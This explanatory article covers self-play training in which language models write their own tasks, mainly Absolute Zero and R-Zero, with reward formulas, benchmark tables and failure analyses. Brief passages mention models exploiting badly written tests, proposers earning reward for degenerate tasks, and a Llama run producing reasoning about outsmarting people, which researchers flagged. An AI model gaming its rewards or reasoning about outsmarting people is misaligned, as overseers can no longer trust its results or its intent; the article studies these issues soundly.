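# Models that propose their own training tasks and curricula

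## What does it mean for a model to set its own training tasks?

Self-set training tasks are exercises that an AI model writes for itself, or for a copy of itself, during training. One model, the proposer, invents a problem, and another, the solver, tries to answer it. The training procedure scores both, adjusts them accordingly, and repeats the process without anyone writing exercises by hand. A single model may also play both roles in turn. Most of this work concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model write short computer programs and then answer questions about them, using a Python interpreter to determine the correct answers. R-Zero (2025) has no such check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The idea predates language models. In POET (2019), simulated environments changed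 along with the programs learning in them.

### Learning from a mechanical check

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, a scorer grades these answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities, to make the better answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, trains the model to imitate worked solutions, which someone has to write first.

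The grade can come from a person, or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's final number with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and usually returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This check requires only the question and a way to recognise a correct answer, not sample reasoning. It takes little compute and is hard to sway with persuasive wording, though a model can still exploit a badly written test.

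*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became the standard way of turning such grades into an update. The model makes a group of attempts at one question, where each attempt (also called a rollout) is one sampled answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. It then makes attempts with positive results more likely, token by token, and those with negative results less likely, with a cap on how far one step can move any token's probability. The main earlier method needed a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training runs, adds that comparing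 attempts within a group is also fairer, because they all answer the same question and its difficulty cancels out.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 3 of 8 attempts. Its solve rate, the share of its attempts that the checker marks correct, is 0.375, which is also the group's average score. Subtracting this average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model does not change.

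How much the model learns therefore depends on how evenly its attempts split between success and failure. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong scores the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which for k correct attempts out of G is √(k(G − k))/G. This is largest at an even split and zero when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Verma describes an early run on a task far too hard for the model, in which every attempt in every group failed and the average reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

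### Why let the model write the questions?

Automatic checking removes the need for people to grade answers, but people still have to write the questions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that every new question still needs its own answer or test. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and in rare cases around $20,000. Barber and Denain also cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. The people they spoke to found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them.

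Those prices are for custom-made tasks, such as fixing a bug in a software project or operating a replica of a business website. Maths questions are much easier to produce. Absolute Zero and R-Zero use short programs and questions with short answers, so the argument from cost is weakest for the kinds of task for which the method became known.

A stronger argument is that existing collections contain too few useful questions. DeepSeek's 2024 training run used about 144,000 questions related to two standard collections, GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths), with 64 attempts at each question, and the trained model then scored 51.7% on MATH. Two years later, according to *Too Correct to Learn* (2026), strong models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 could solve most of MATH before any such training began. New collections soon become too easy as well, because developers train on them almost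 as soon as they appear. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a paper from ETH Zurich, states that questions a model already answers reliably are of no use in current training. Questions that a model almost never solves are little better. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded solve rates of some 215,000 maths problems that, with eight attempts at each, 44% of the groups would be all right or all wrong, so nearly half of the attempts would contribute nothing to training.

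A fixed set of training tasks becomes less useful as the model improves, because more of the questions become too easy to learn from, while those it never solves still give no signal. A proposer could keep writing new questions at the solver's current level, producing a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that suits the learner's current ability. One experiment suggests that well-chosen easier questions can help a great deal. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 maths problems that a model had failed at every attempt and collected solutions from stronger models. The weaker model was then given, as part of its prompt, simpler subproblems that required a skill used in those solutions. It solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy on them rose from zero to 46.9%. However, the subproblems drew on stronger models' solutions, and a proposer no abler than its solver would have to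 find useful subproblems without that help.

Zhao and colleagues add a longer-term reason. If AI systems exceed human intelligence, tasks that people write may teach them little more, and a model that can learn only from such tasks would stop improving.

Two other remedies for the same shortage get more out of existing questions without adding new ones. Verma recommends partial credit, so that scores can vary within a group even when every answer is wrong, but warns that graded scores give the model more ways to cheat. The ETH researchers look for signals other than correctness to distinguish one right answer from another.

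People are still involved when a model sets its own tasks. Yang and colleagues sort training methods by which parts still need human input during learning, and they stress that people may still supply the objectives, starting data, tools and environments. Even a model that starts with no exercises has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before its first round.

### One round, from proposal to update

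A typical round begins with a prompt that asks the proposer for new tasks. The prompt often includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Suppose the proposer writes three small programs, each with an input, and the task is to work out what each one returns. The first sorts a list of twelve words by their last letters and joins every third word. The second returns the longer of two words. The third computes the average length of the words in a list, but its input is an empty list.

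Before the solver sees any of the three programs, a code executor runs them. The averaging program divides by zero and crashes, so the system discards it. The other two run, and their true output becomes the answer key. Code is convenient here because the proposer can invent a question without needing to know the answer.

The solver, which has to work out the answer without running the program, now makes eight attempts at each surviving task, and a checker compares the attempts with the key. The solver receives 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each incorrect one. Suppose it gets the word-sorting task right in 3 of 8 attempts and the longer-word task in all 8. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues use, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if the solver always or never gets the task right. The word-sorting task stays, and the proposer receives 0.625 for it. The proposer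 receives 0 for the longer-word task, which under GRPO also leaves the solver unchanged.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Proposer's reward (rule of Zhao and colleagues) | Strength of the solver's update under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column follows from Bay and Yearick's formula and describes GRPO, not Absolute Zero, which compares attempts across a whole type of task. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, but the solver's update is strongest when it succeeds in four. Yang and colleagues describe a reward, the solve rate multiplied by one minus the solve rate, that would peak at four in eight, as the solver's update does.

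The update then makes the solver more likely to produce attempts like its successful ones, and the proposer more likely to write tasks like those that earned more reward than the others. If one model plays both roles, both updates change the same weights. The next round starts from the updated model, so the proposed tasks change. Once the solver gets word-sorting puzzles right seven times in eight, for example, they earn the proposer a reward of 0.125 instead of 0.625, so it can earn more by writing harder tasks.

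Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate. If the solver gets a task right 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and the task will then look the same as one with no solution. More attempts would improve the estimate, but according to Verma, generating attempts already takes most of the time in a training step.

### Synthetic data and self-play

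Models can write training data, for themselves or for other models, without adapting it to the learner's results. In Self-Instruct (2022), for example, a language model wrote instructions and responses, a filter removed near-duplicates, and the model trained on what remained. Such data is fixed once written, so a model can exhaust it. In a proposer–solver loop, the solver's latest results determine which proposals earn a reward, and so influence what the proposer writes next. Methods that pick the next exercise from an existing pool also respond to the learner, but they cannot create new exercises.

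The other closely related method is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess this way. SPIRAL (2025) applies self-play to language models. A single model plays both sides of two-player, zero-sum text games, and the result of each game determines its reward. Because the model is its own opponent, the games get harder as it improves, without anyone setting the difficulty.

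A proposer is a different sort of opponent from a player in a game such as Go. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as part of the learner's environment because it is "not a peer competing or collaborating within the same task". The rules of Go settle which moves are legal and who has won, so neither player can gain an advantage by making a meaningless move, whereas a proposer can write a question that makes no sense. A proposer also shouldn't simply try to beat the solver. Yang and colleagues note that a proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures would drift towards unsolvable noise, and one rewarded only for the solver's successes would drift towards trivial questions.

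### Three demands on a proposed task

A proposed task has to be valid, it has to be of useful difficulty, and it has to be worth learning from.

A valid task makes sense, has a solution, and comes with a correct answer key. The code executor ensures much of this for small programs. Validity is harder to establish for other tasks, and the solve rate is a poor measure of it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would not trust a task with a solve rate of zero unless a person had solved it independently, because the task might be impossible.

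A task is usefully difficult if the current solver sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. As rough limits for the tasks they build, several of the same interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one would retire a task at around 70%. Difficulty is the only one of the three properties that the loop measures directly.

No part of the loop measures whether a task is worth learning from. Imagine a program that applies forty trivial changes to a string of letters. It runs without error, and the solver loses its place in five attempts out of eight. The proposer therefore earns 0.625, the same reward it got for the word-sorting puzzle, for a task that tests little beyond keeping track of many steps. It could then write a thousand more of them with different letters. A task that earns the proposer its reward while teaching the solver nothing is a degenerate task, whether the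 cause is a hidden flaw, triviality, repetition or padding. Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward, in principle, as the expected improvement from training on a task. In practice, their system bases the reward on the solve rate, which takes far less computation to obtain, and trains the proposer on that.

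## How does Absolute Zero learn from programs it writes itself?

Absolute Zero builds each training task from a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. It hides one of these parts, and the same language model that proposed the task has to supply it. Zhao and colleagues use the name Absolute Zero for the general idea of a model that learns only from tasks it has proposed. They call their system the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

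### One program, three kinds of task

Eight lines of code are enough to show how this works.

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total = total + n
        else:
            total = total * 2
    return total
```

The program goes through a list of numbers and keeps a running total that starts at 0. It adds each odd number to the total and doubles the total at each even number. For the input [3, 4, 5], the total goes from 0 to 3, doubles to 6 and ends at 11.

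Absolute Zero turns such a program into three types of task, with names taken from logic. Deduction works from a rule and a case to a result, abduction from a result back to a possible cause, and induction from examples to the rule.

| Task type | What the solver receives | What it has to supply | How the code executor checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 4, 5] | The output | Compares the answer with 11, the output it recorded when it ran the program |
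| Abduction | The program and the output 11 | An input that gives 11 | Runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with 11 |
| Induction | Five inputs with their outputs, and a short message about the program | A program | Runs the solver's program on ten inputs, including five that the solver did not receive |

On deduction tasks, the models learned during training to go through a program line by line and note the intermediate results.

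An abduction task often has many right answers. The inputs [5, 2, 1] and [11] also produce 11, and the executor accepts either because it checks only whether the program returns the right output. The answer [11] avoids the doubling rule, so an abduction task can be much easier than its program looks. In one task from training, the program computed the running totals of a list and returned the first total that some later total exceeded by exactly a given target. The solver needed an input that returned 1. It tried several lists that failed before arriving at [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1, which gives running totals of 2, 1 and 2. This answer counted as correct even though the proposer had stored a different input.

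Induction needs more preparation. The proposer receives an existing program and writes ten inputs for it, plus a message to help the solver. For the program above, the message might be that odd and even numbers change a running total in different ways. The executor computes the ten outputs, and the solver receives five of the input-output pairs. The other five stay hidden so that the solver can't succeed with a program that merely lists the pairs it received and returns the stored output for each. That program would fail on a hidden input such as [3, 6, 6, 1], whose output is 13.

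Infinitely many programs fit any ten pairs, so the message is there to narrow the choice. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which analyses the same tasks, describes induction as the hardest of them, because the solver has to find the pattern in the examples and express it as code.

### From one seed program to a stock of tasks

Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one example, the identity function, a program that returns its input unchanged. They note that the model could have started without it or with a richer set of programs. When they started from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, the model's coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, and its maths scores were lower.

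Before any weight updates, the model writes 256 valid program–input pairs in four batches of 64. The system copies these pairs into two memories, one for deduction and one for abduction, and then builds an induction memory of the same size from the same programs.

Each of the 500 training steps then begins with 64 new proposals for each task type. For a deduction or abduction task, the system shows the model six earlier tasks as examples, drawn at random from the matching memory, and tells it to write something different. For an induction task, it draws one program from the deduction or abduction memory and asks the model for inputs and a message. A full run therefore produces at most 96,000 proposals.

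The model writes the exercises, but people still choose the general kind of task through a fairly detailed prompt. The prompt includes instructions to write programs that require "deep algorithmic reasoning" and transform their data several times, so that the solver has to keep track of changing values. It suggests trees, graphs, recursion and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones), and it describes the exercise as an I.Q. test. It also lists things the programs must avoid, such as random numbers, dates and reading files.

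Every valid task enters the memory, even if it earned the proposer no reward. The solver also trains on every valid task from the current step, plus older ones when the proposer produces fewer than 64 of a type. When a task is too easy or impossible, the proposer's reward makes similar tasks less likely in later steps but does not filter out the task itself, which can still reappear as an example in a prompt.

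### What the executor accepts

Absolute Zero uses three checks, together called its data gate, to decide which proposed programs become training tasks.

1. The executor runs the program on the proposed input. The program has to finish without an error and return something.
2. The system searches the program for banned modules, which are ready-made packages of Python code.
3. The executor runs the program again and compares the outputs. If they differ, the system rejects the program, because a changing output cannot serve as an answer key.

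For an induction task, all ten inputs have to produce valid outputs.

The executor gets the correct answers by running the program, so a task is still sound if a bug makes the program do something the proposer didn't intend. But Absolute Zero places no constraints on the message in an induction task, so the message could describe the program wrongly and the task would still pass validation.

Running a program twice is only an approximate test of whether it always gives the same result. A program that returned heads or tails at random would pass half of the time. Zhao and colleagues stopped at two runs to save computation, and the ban on Python's random-number module should catch most such programs.

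The safety check is weaker than it may sound. Several of the 15 entries on the printed list of restricted modules, such as those for dates and random numbers, have more to do with repeatable output than with harm. The paper's text gives shutil, which can delete whole folders, as an example of a restricted package, but the list does not include it. Zhao and colleagues recommend a dedicated outside service for running the code more safely.

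### Scoring two roles and updating one model

The solver's reward depends on whether the executor accepts its answer. As in the word-sorting example, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts, or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. Zhao and colleagues describe the two roles as mildly adversarial because one role's rewards often fell when the other's rose, but the zero reward for unsolvable tasks kept the proposer from working purely against the solver.

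Absolute Zero combines these rewards into a single update to one set of weights. It compares each result with others from the same role and task type, because the solver's update uses only one attempt per task and GRPO needs several attempts at the same question. Two roles and three task types make six groups, each with 64 results per step. The system applies GRPO's calculation to each group separately, using that group's average and standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues call the method Task-Relative REINFORCE++, after REINFORCE++, an earlier algorithm that uses a single average for the whole batch.

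Suppose the solver gets 70% of deduction tasks and 20% of induction tasks right. If the system pooled these results, the average would be 45%, and every correct answer would receive a weight of about +1.11 and every wrong one −0.90. Most deduction answers would then become more likely and most induction answers less likely, mainly because deduction tasks are easier. These effects would tend to cancel out over many batches, but they would add noise to each update. With separate averages, a correct deduction answer receives +0.65 and a wrong one −1.53, while a correct induction answer receives +2.00 and a wrong one −0.50, so a rare success on a hard type of task has a large effect and a common failure has a small one.

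A drawback of this design is that part of the solver's update goes to tasks it always gets right, even though the proposer earns nothing for them. Under GRPO, these tasks would leave the model unchanged, but here a correct answer still scores above the average for its task type, so the model becomes more likely to produce that answer.

### How the tasks change during training

The reward is meant to keep the difficulty of the tasks matched to the solver's ability. To test this, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, used the published Absolute Zero code to collect 800 deduction questions from different points in training. They gave both the fully trained 7-billion-weight model and the model it had started from eight attempts at each question. Because the solvers stayed fixed, any change in the solve rate had to come from the questions. Later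 questions had lower solve rates and drew longer answers, so the proposer had learned to write harder tasks. The trained model also adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the original did.

Zhao and colleagues had found a similar trend by measuring the programs. Two standard measures of code complexity rose during training, as did two measures of variety. One was based on how much each new program differed from the examples in its prompt, and the other on how rarely its answer had come up before. The reward included none of these measures, and adding them did not significantly change performance. Answers also grew longer, most of all on abduction tasks, where the solver tends to try one input after another.

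### Scores before and after

Harder questions and longer answers don't show that the model has become better at anything else, so Zhao and colleagues tested their models on nine public benchmarks, none of which uses the format of the training tasks. Three test coding: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. The other six are mainly maths: the American competition papers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, a sample of 500 questions from the MATH collection, OlympiadBench, and Minerva, which also includes science questions. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the maths average.

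The main experiments started from two 7B models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a general one and a Coder version specialised for programming. Other experiments used different model sizes and Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Maths, before and after | Overall, before and after | Best listed rival from the same starting model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | None listed |
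| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 44.3 (AceCoder) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | None listed |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 48.6 (Open-Reasoner-Zero) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 20.5 (SimpleRL-Zoo) |

The rivals in the last column learned from curated problems. The paper's main result is the 7B Coder model's score of 50.4, which is 1.8 points above the best rival of that size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 maths and science questions. However, the two systems started from different models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 7B, and Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 from that model, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Training on curated questions also gave a higher score with Llama. Absolute Zero scored about 6 points higher when both methods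 started from the Coder model.

The 7B Coder model compared better with its rivals in coding than in maths. Its coding average of 61.6 was 0.3 points above the best rival's. Most of its coding gain came from LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 19.9 to 31.7, while its MBPP+ score barely changed. Its maths average of 39.1 was below that of three of the four rivals trained on maths problems, the best of which reached 45.8.

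The strongest evidence for Absolute Zero is how much its training on code improves maths. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised the maths score of the 7B Coder model by 15.2 points and that of the general model by 10.9, while six rival models trained on coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. The comparison somewhat favours Absolute Zero, because four of the six rivals started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and which scored 37.0 on maths, so they had less room to improve. But the two rivals that started from the Coder model gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points, less than a third of Absolute Zero's gain from the same start.

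According to the paper's list of training data, the Instruct version learned from about a million worked examples and 150,000 further pairs for reinforcement learning. Its overall score was 46.7. Absolute Zero brought the general 7B model to almost exactly the same score without any of this data, so it roughly matched the result of conventional training rather than improving on it.

### How far to trust the numbers

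Some of the tests are very small. *AlphaOne* (2025), which uses several of them, lists 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 40 in AMC 2023, and AIME 2025 also has 30. Each test has equal weight in the maths average, so these 100 problems make up half of the maths score and a quarter of the overall score. One extra correct answer on either AIME test raises the overall score by almost 0.3 points, as much as the 7B Coder model's lead in coding.

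Chance plays a large part in such scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points and were largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. *G-Zero* (2026), which applies training on self-set tasks to open-ended writing, reports a standard deviation of about 8 points on AIME for a model that gets 30% right. Zhao and colleagues avoided random choices by having each model always pick its most likely next token. This makes a score repeatable, but a 30-question test is still an imprecise measure of a model's ability.

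Most of the gains are too large to be due to chance. The 7B Coder model rose from 54.0 to 72.6 on the 500 MATH questions, where chance accounts for a standard deviation of only about 2 points. It also gained 16 points on OlympiadBench and 19 on Minerva. Its rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 is weaker evidence, because it means only 6 correct answers instead of 2.

Results also vary between training runs. *CompassPlay* (2026) trained the 7B Coder model with Absolute Zero's reward three times, using a different random seed each time. The runs had a mean of 56.9 on the paper's own average of three scores, with a standard deviation of 0.7, though the standard deviation on one of those scores was 1.6. If the nine-test average varies by a similar amount, a 10-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but a 1.8-point lead over a rival could easily change if both were trained again.

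Larger models also seem to gain more. The Coder models gained 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. The 7B and 14B models started from nearly the same overall score, so their starting points do not explain the difference in gains. On tests that closely resemble the training tasks, the 3B model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger two continued. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method helps more capable models more, which would also fit the small gain for Llama, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. The general 14B model, for example, gained about 8 points on the same average, and its HumanEval+ score fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

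A model's programming skill may matter as much as its size. The Coder version of the 7B model started below the general version on maths but finished above it, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that early skill with code helps the whole process. The method depends on a model that can write working programs, and Llama started with a score of 0.0 on LiveCodeBench. During its run, Llama also produced a passage of reasoning about outsmarting people, which the researchers flagged as a safety concern.

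The published results cover models of up to 14B parameters, which were small even for 2025. Far stronger models now exist, and some already solve most of MATH before this kind of training begins, so they could not show the same large rise on that test. The results don't show whether a much stronger model would still learn anything from short programs it writes itself.

### Which parts of the design matter

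To find out which components produced the gains, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained the general 7B model again.

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Each removal lowered the overall score by about 3 points, and almost all of the loss was in maths. Coding scores stayed within a point of each other. Showing the proposer earlier tasks mattered about as much as including induction tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples make the proposals more varied and so cover more kinds of reasoning. Training only the solver, with the current model still writing the tasks, lowered the score by less, 1.4 points.

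Zhao and colleagues conclude that each of the three task types makes a distinct and essential contribution. The evidence for induction is reasonable, since dropping it lowered the maths score by 5 points, but the evidence for abduction is much weaker. The version with both deduction and abduction scored only 0.5 points higher than the version with deduction alone, a difference of less than two AIME answers. They did not test a version that kept induction but left out abduction, and their table gives a single score for each version, with no measure of variation between runs.

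The simplest version in the table trains only on deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts what a program will return. It scored 43.3 overall, up from 39.8 for the untrained model. This gain is half of the full system's 7 points.

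## How does R-Zero manage with nothing to check its answers?

Absolute Zero runs code to get its answer keys, whereas R-Zero uses the most common answer among its solver's own attempts. This answer is called a pseudo-label because it serves as an answer key although nobody has checked it. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was developed at Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle and three American universities. The researchers trained it on mathematics, where answers are short and objective enough for a program to tell whether two attempts agree.

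### Two copies that take turns

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. One copy becomes the proposer, which Huang and colleagues call the challenger, and the other becomes the solver. The copies have separate weights, unlike the two roles in Absolute Zero, and each stays frozen while the other trains.

1. The proposer trains for five steps. Its prompt tells it to act as an expert setter of competition problems and to write a new one that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The frozen solver attempts each question ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how far those attempts agree.
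2. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again attempts each one ten times. The system keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the attempts give the most common answer, and it stores that answer as the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. It makes five attempts at each and receives 1 for an attempt that matches the label and 0 for any other.

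The main results come after three rounds. The prompt also asks the proposer for its own final answer, but only the solver's vote determines the label.

If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's basic reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|. A question earns 1 if five of ten attempts agree, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at p = ½ with a theoretical result that the gap between the current solver and an ideal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest there. In that result, p is the chance that an attempt earns a reward, which in R-Zero means matching the most common answer.

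A penalty discourages the proposer from repeating questions. The system groups similar questions in a batch using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share, and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that falls in its group. In a batch of 128, each of 32 variations on one problem would lose 0.25, while a question unlike any other would lose less than 0.01. Because BLEU compares wording, it can miss the same problem written in different words, a weakness that R-Diverse, a successor to R-Zero, aims to fix.

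### How a wrong answer becomes the label

The share p resembles the solve rate in Absolute Zero, but it measures only how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the proposer asks how many ways six people can split into three pairs. The right answer is 15. A common mistake is to choose the pairs one after another, which gives 15 × 6 × 1 = 90, and forget that the order of the pairs does not matter. Suppose five of the solver's ten attempts give 90, three give 15, and the other two give 30 and 45.

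The most common answer is 90, so p is 0.5 and the proposer earns the highest possible reward. The question also passes the filter, with 90 as its label. If three of the solver's five training attempts then give 90, one gives 15 and one gives 45, GRPO assigns a weight of +0.82 to each 90 and −1.22 to each of the other two. The update therefore discourages the correct solution as much as the random error. All of these numbers would be the same if the five agreeing attempts had been right.

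Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also controls quality, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. But the filter's upper limit removes the questions with the most reliable labels. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) checked the votes of Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models used for R-Zero, against a collection with known answers. Larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy dropped sharply for small ones. R-Zero counts a question as useful when the solver is divided on it, but the solver's vote is least reliable on those questions.

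### What the solver gained

Huang and colleagues tested four base models, two from the Qwen3 family and two OctoThinker models, which are Llama 3.1 models with further training. The maths score averages seven tests. The general score averages three tests of reasoning in other subjects, including graduate-level questions.

| Base model | Maths, before and after R-Zero | Maths, Absolute Zero | General, before and after R-Zero | General, Absolute Zero |
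|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.57 → 49.93 | 46.42 | 26.34 → 31.15 | 29.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.64 → 53.72 | 52.68 | 31.98 → 34.50 | 34.40 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 26.64 → 29.32 | 27.23 | 7.47 → 11.12 | 16.03 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 36.41 → 38.52 | 36.60 | 11.70 → 23.00 | 18.40 |

R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in maths with every starting model, though only by about a point with Qwen3 8B. Part of its gain appears even when the proposer is never trained. R-Zero was also trained on maths, while Absolute Zero was trained on code. On the general tests, Absolute Zero was well ahead with the smallest model and level with R-Zero with Qwen3 8B.

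Some of the figures in the R-Zero paper are inconsistent. The abstract gives the 4B model's gains as 6.49 points in maths and 7.54 in general reasoning, but the tables give 7.36 and 4.81. The same trained model scores 49.93 in the main table and 49.07 in the table of ablations (experiments that remove one component), so differences of less than a point mean little here.

Both safeguards against bad questions made a larger difference than that. Without the repetition penalty, the 4B model's maths score fell from 49.07 to 45.76 and its general score from 31.15 to 28.73. Without the filter, they fell to 47.35 and 26.69.

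Huang and colleagues also compared R-Zero with ordinary training on a public collection of labelled maths problems. The 4B model scored 48.99 after training on the labelled problems alone, almost exactly the same as after R-Zero alone. It scored 51.34 after two rounds of R-Zero followed by the labelled problems. With the same sequence, the 8B model scored 3.69 points higher than with the labelled problems alone.

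### Labels that get worse every round

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels by sampling 200 of the filtered questions from each of the first three rounds and having OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them. Treating GPT-4o's answers as correct, they found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. With 200 questions per round, the drop from 69% to 63% could be due to chance, but the drop from 79% to 63% is too large for that.

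Over the same period the questions became harder. The solver from the end of round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's. So the proposer did what it was rewarded for, and the vote became less accurate as a result.

Huang and colleagues repeated the check in an appendix, using Google's Gemini as the reference and continuing for a fourth round. The table shows the results of both checks alongside the maths scores of three sizes of Qwen3.

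| Round | Label accuracy, GPT-4o as reference (4B) | Label accuracy, Gemini as reference (4B) | Maths score, 0.6B | Maths score, 1.7B | Maths score, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 27.39 | 39.19 | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 27.15 | 39.20 | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 25.05 | 37.03 | 49.07 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 25.15 | 38.27 | 46.52 |

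By round three the two references differ by 14 points, so the true label accuracy is uncertain. A reference model that makes the same mistakes as the solver will count some wrong labels as right. But both references show a steep fall in accuracy, and according to Gemini most of the labels were wrong by round three.

The scores also fall. Huang and colleagues report that larger models peak later, with the 0.6B model peaking in round one, the 1.7B model in round two and the 4B model in round three. The 1.7B model's peak depends on a difference of a hundredth of a point, so this is a tendency at best. Models of every size made nearly all of their improvement in round one.

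Scores and label accuracy both fall, but Huang and colleagues think that label noise is not the main cause of the drop in scores, because the scores don't start to fall at any particular level of label accuracy. At each model's best checkpoint, the labels were 70.6% accurate for the 0.6B model, 55.2% for the 1.7B model and 48.8% for the 4B model. The researchers suspect model collapse, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases, but they did not test this directly.

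Using separate weights for the two roles slowed the decline. When a single 4B model filled both roles, as in Absolute Zero, its maths score peaked at 47.31 after round one, and its labels were only 32.6% accurate by round three. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### Why so many wrong labels did so little harm

The 4B model was still improving when a third to a half of its labels were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), co-written by R-Zero's first author, offers an explanation. Each update combines many questions and changes one shared set of weights. In the paper's measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question, and the rest came from the others in the batch. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong labels push in scattered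 directions that mostly cancel, because each mistake is particular to its question.

They tested this by computing, for the same attempts, the update that true labels would produce and the update that votes would produce. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the two updates pointed the same way, within measurement error, after correcting for noise from sampling questions. They then deliberately corrupted the true labels. Random errors in up to 30% of cases did not change the update's direction. When they instead chose the errors by a fixed rule based on answer length, errors in 20% of cases cut the similarity from 1, which means the same direction, to 0.29. At 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

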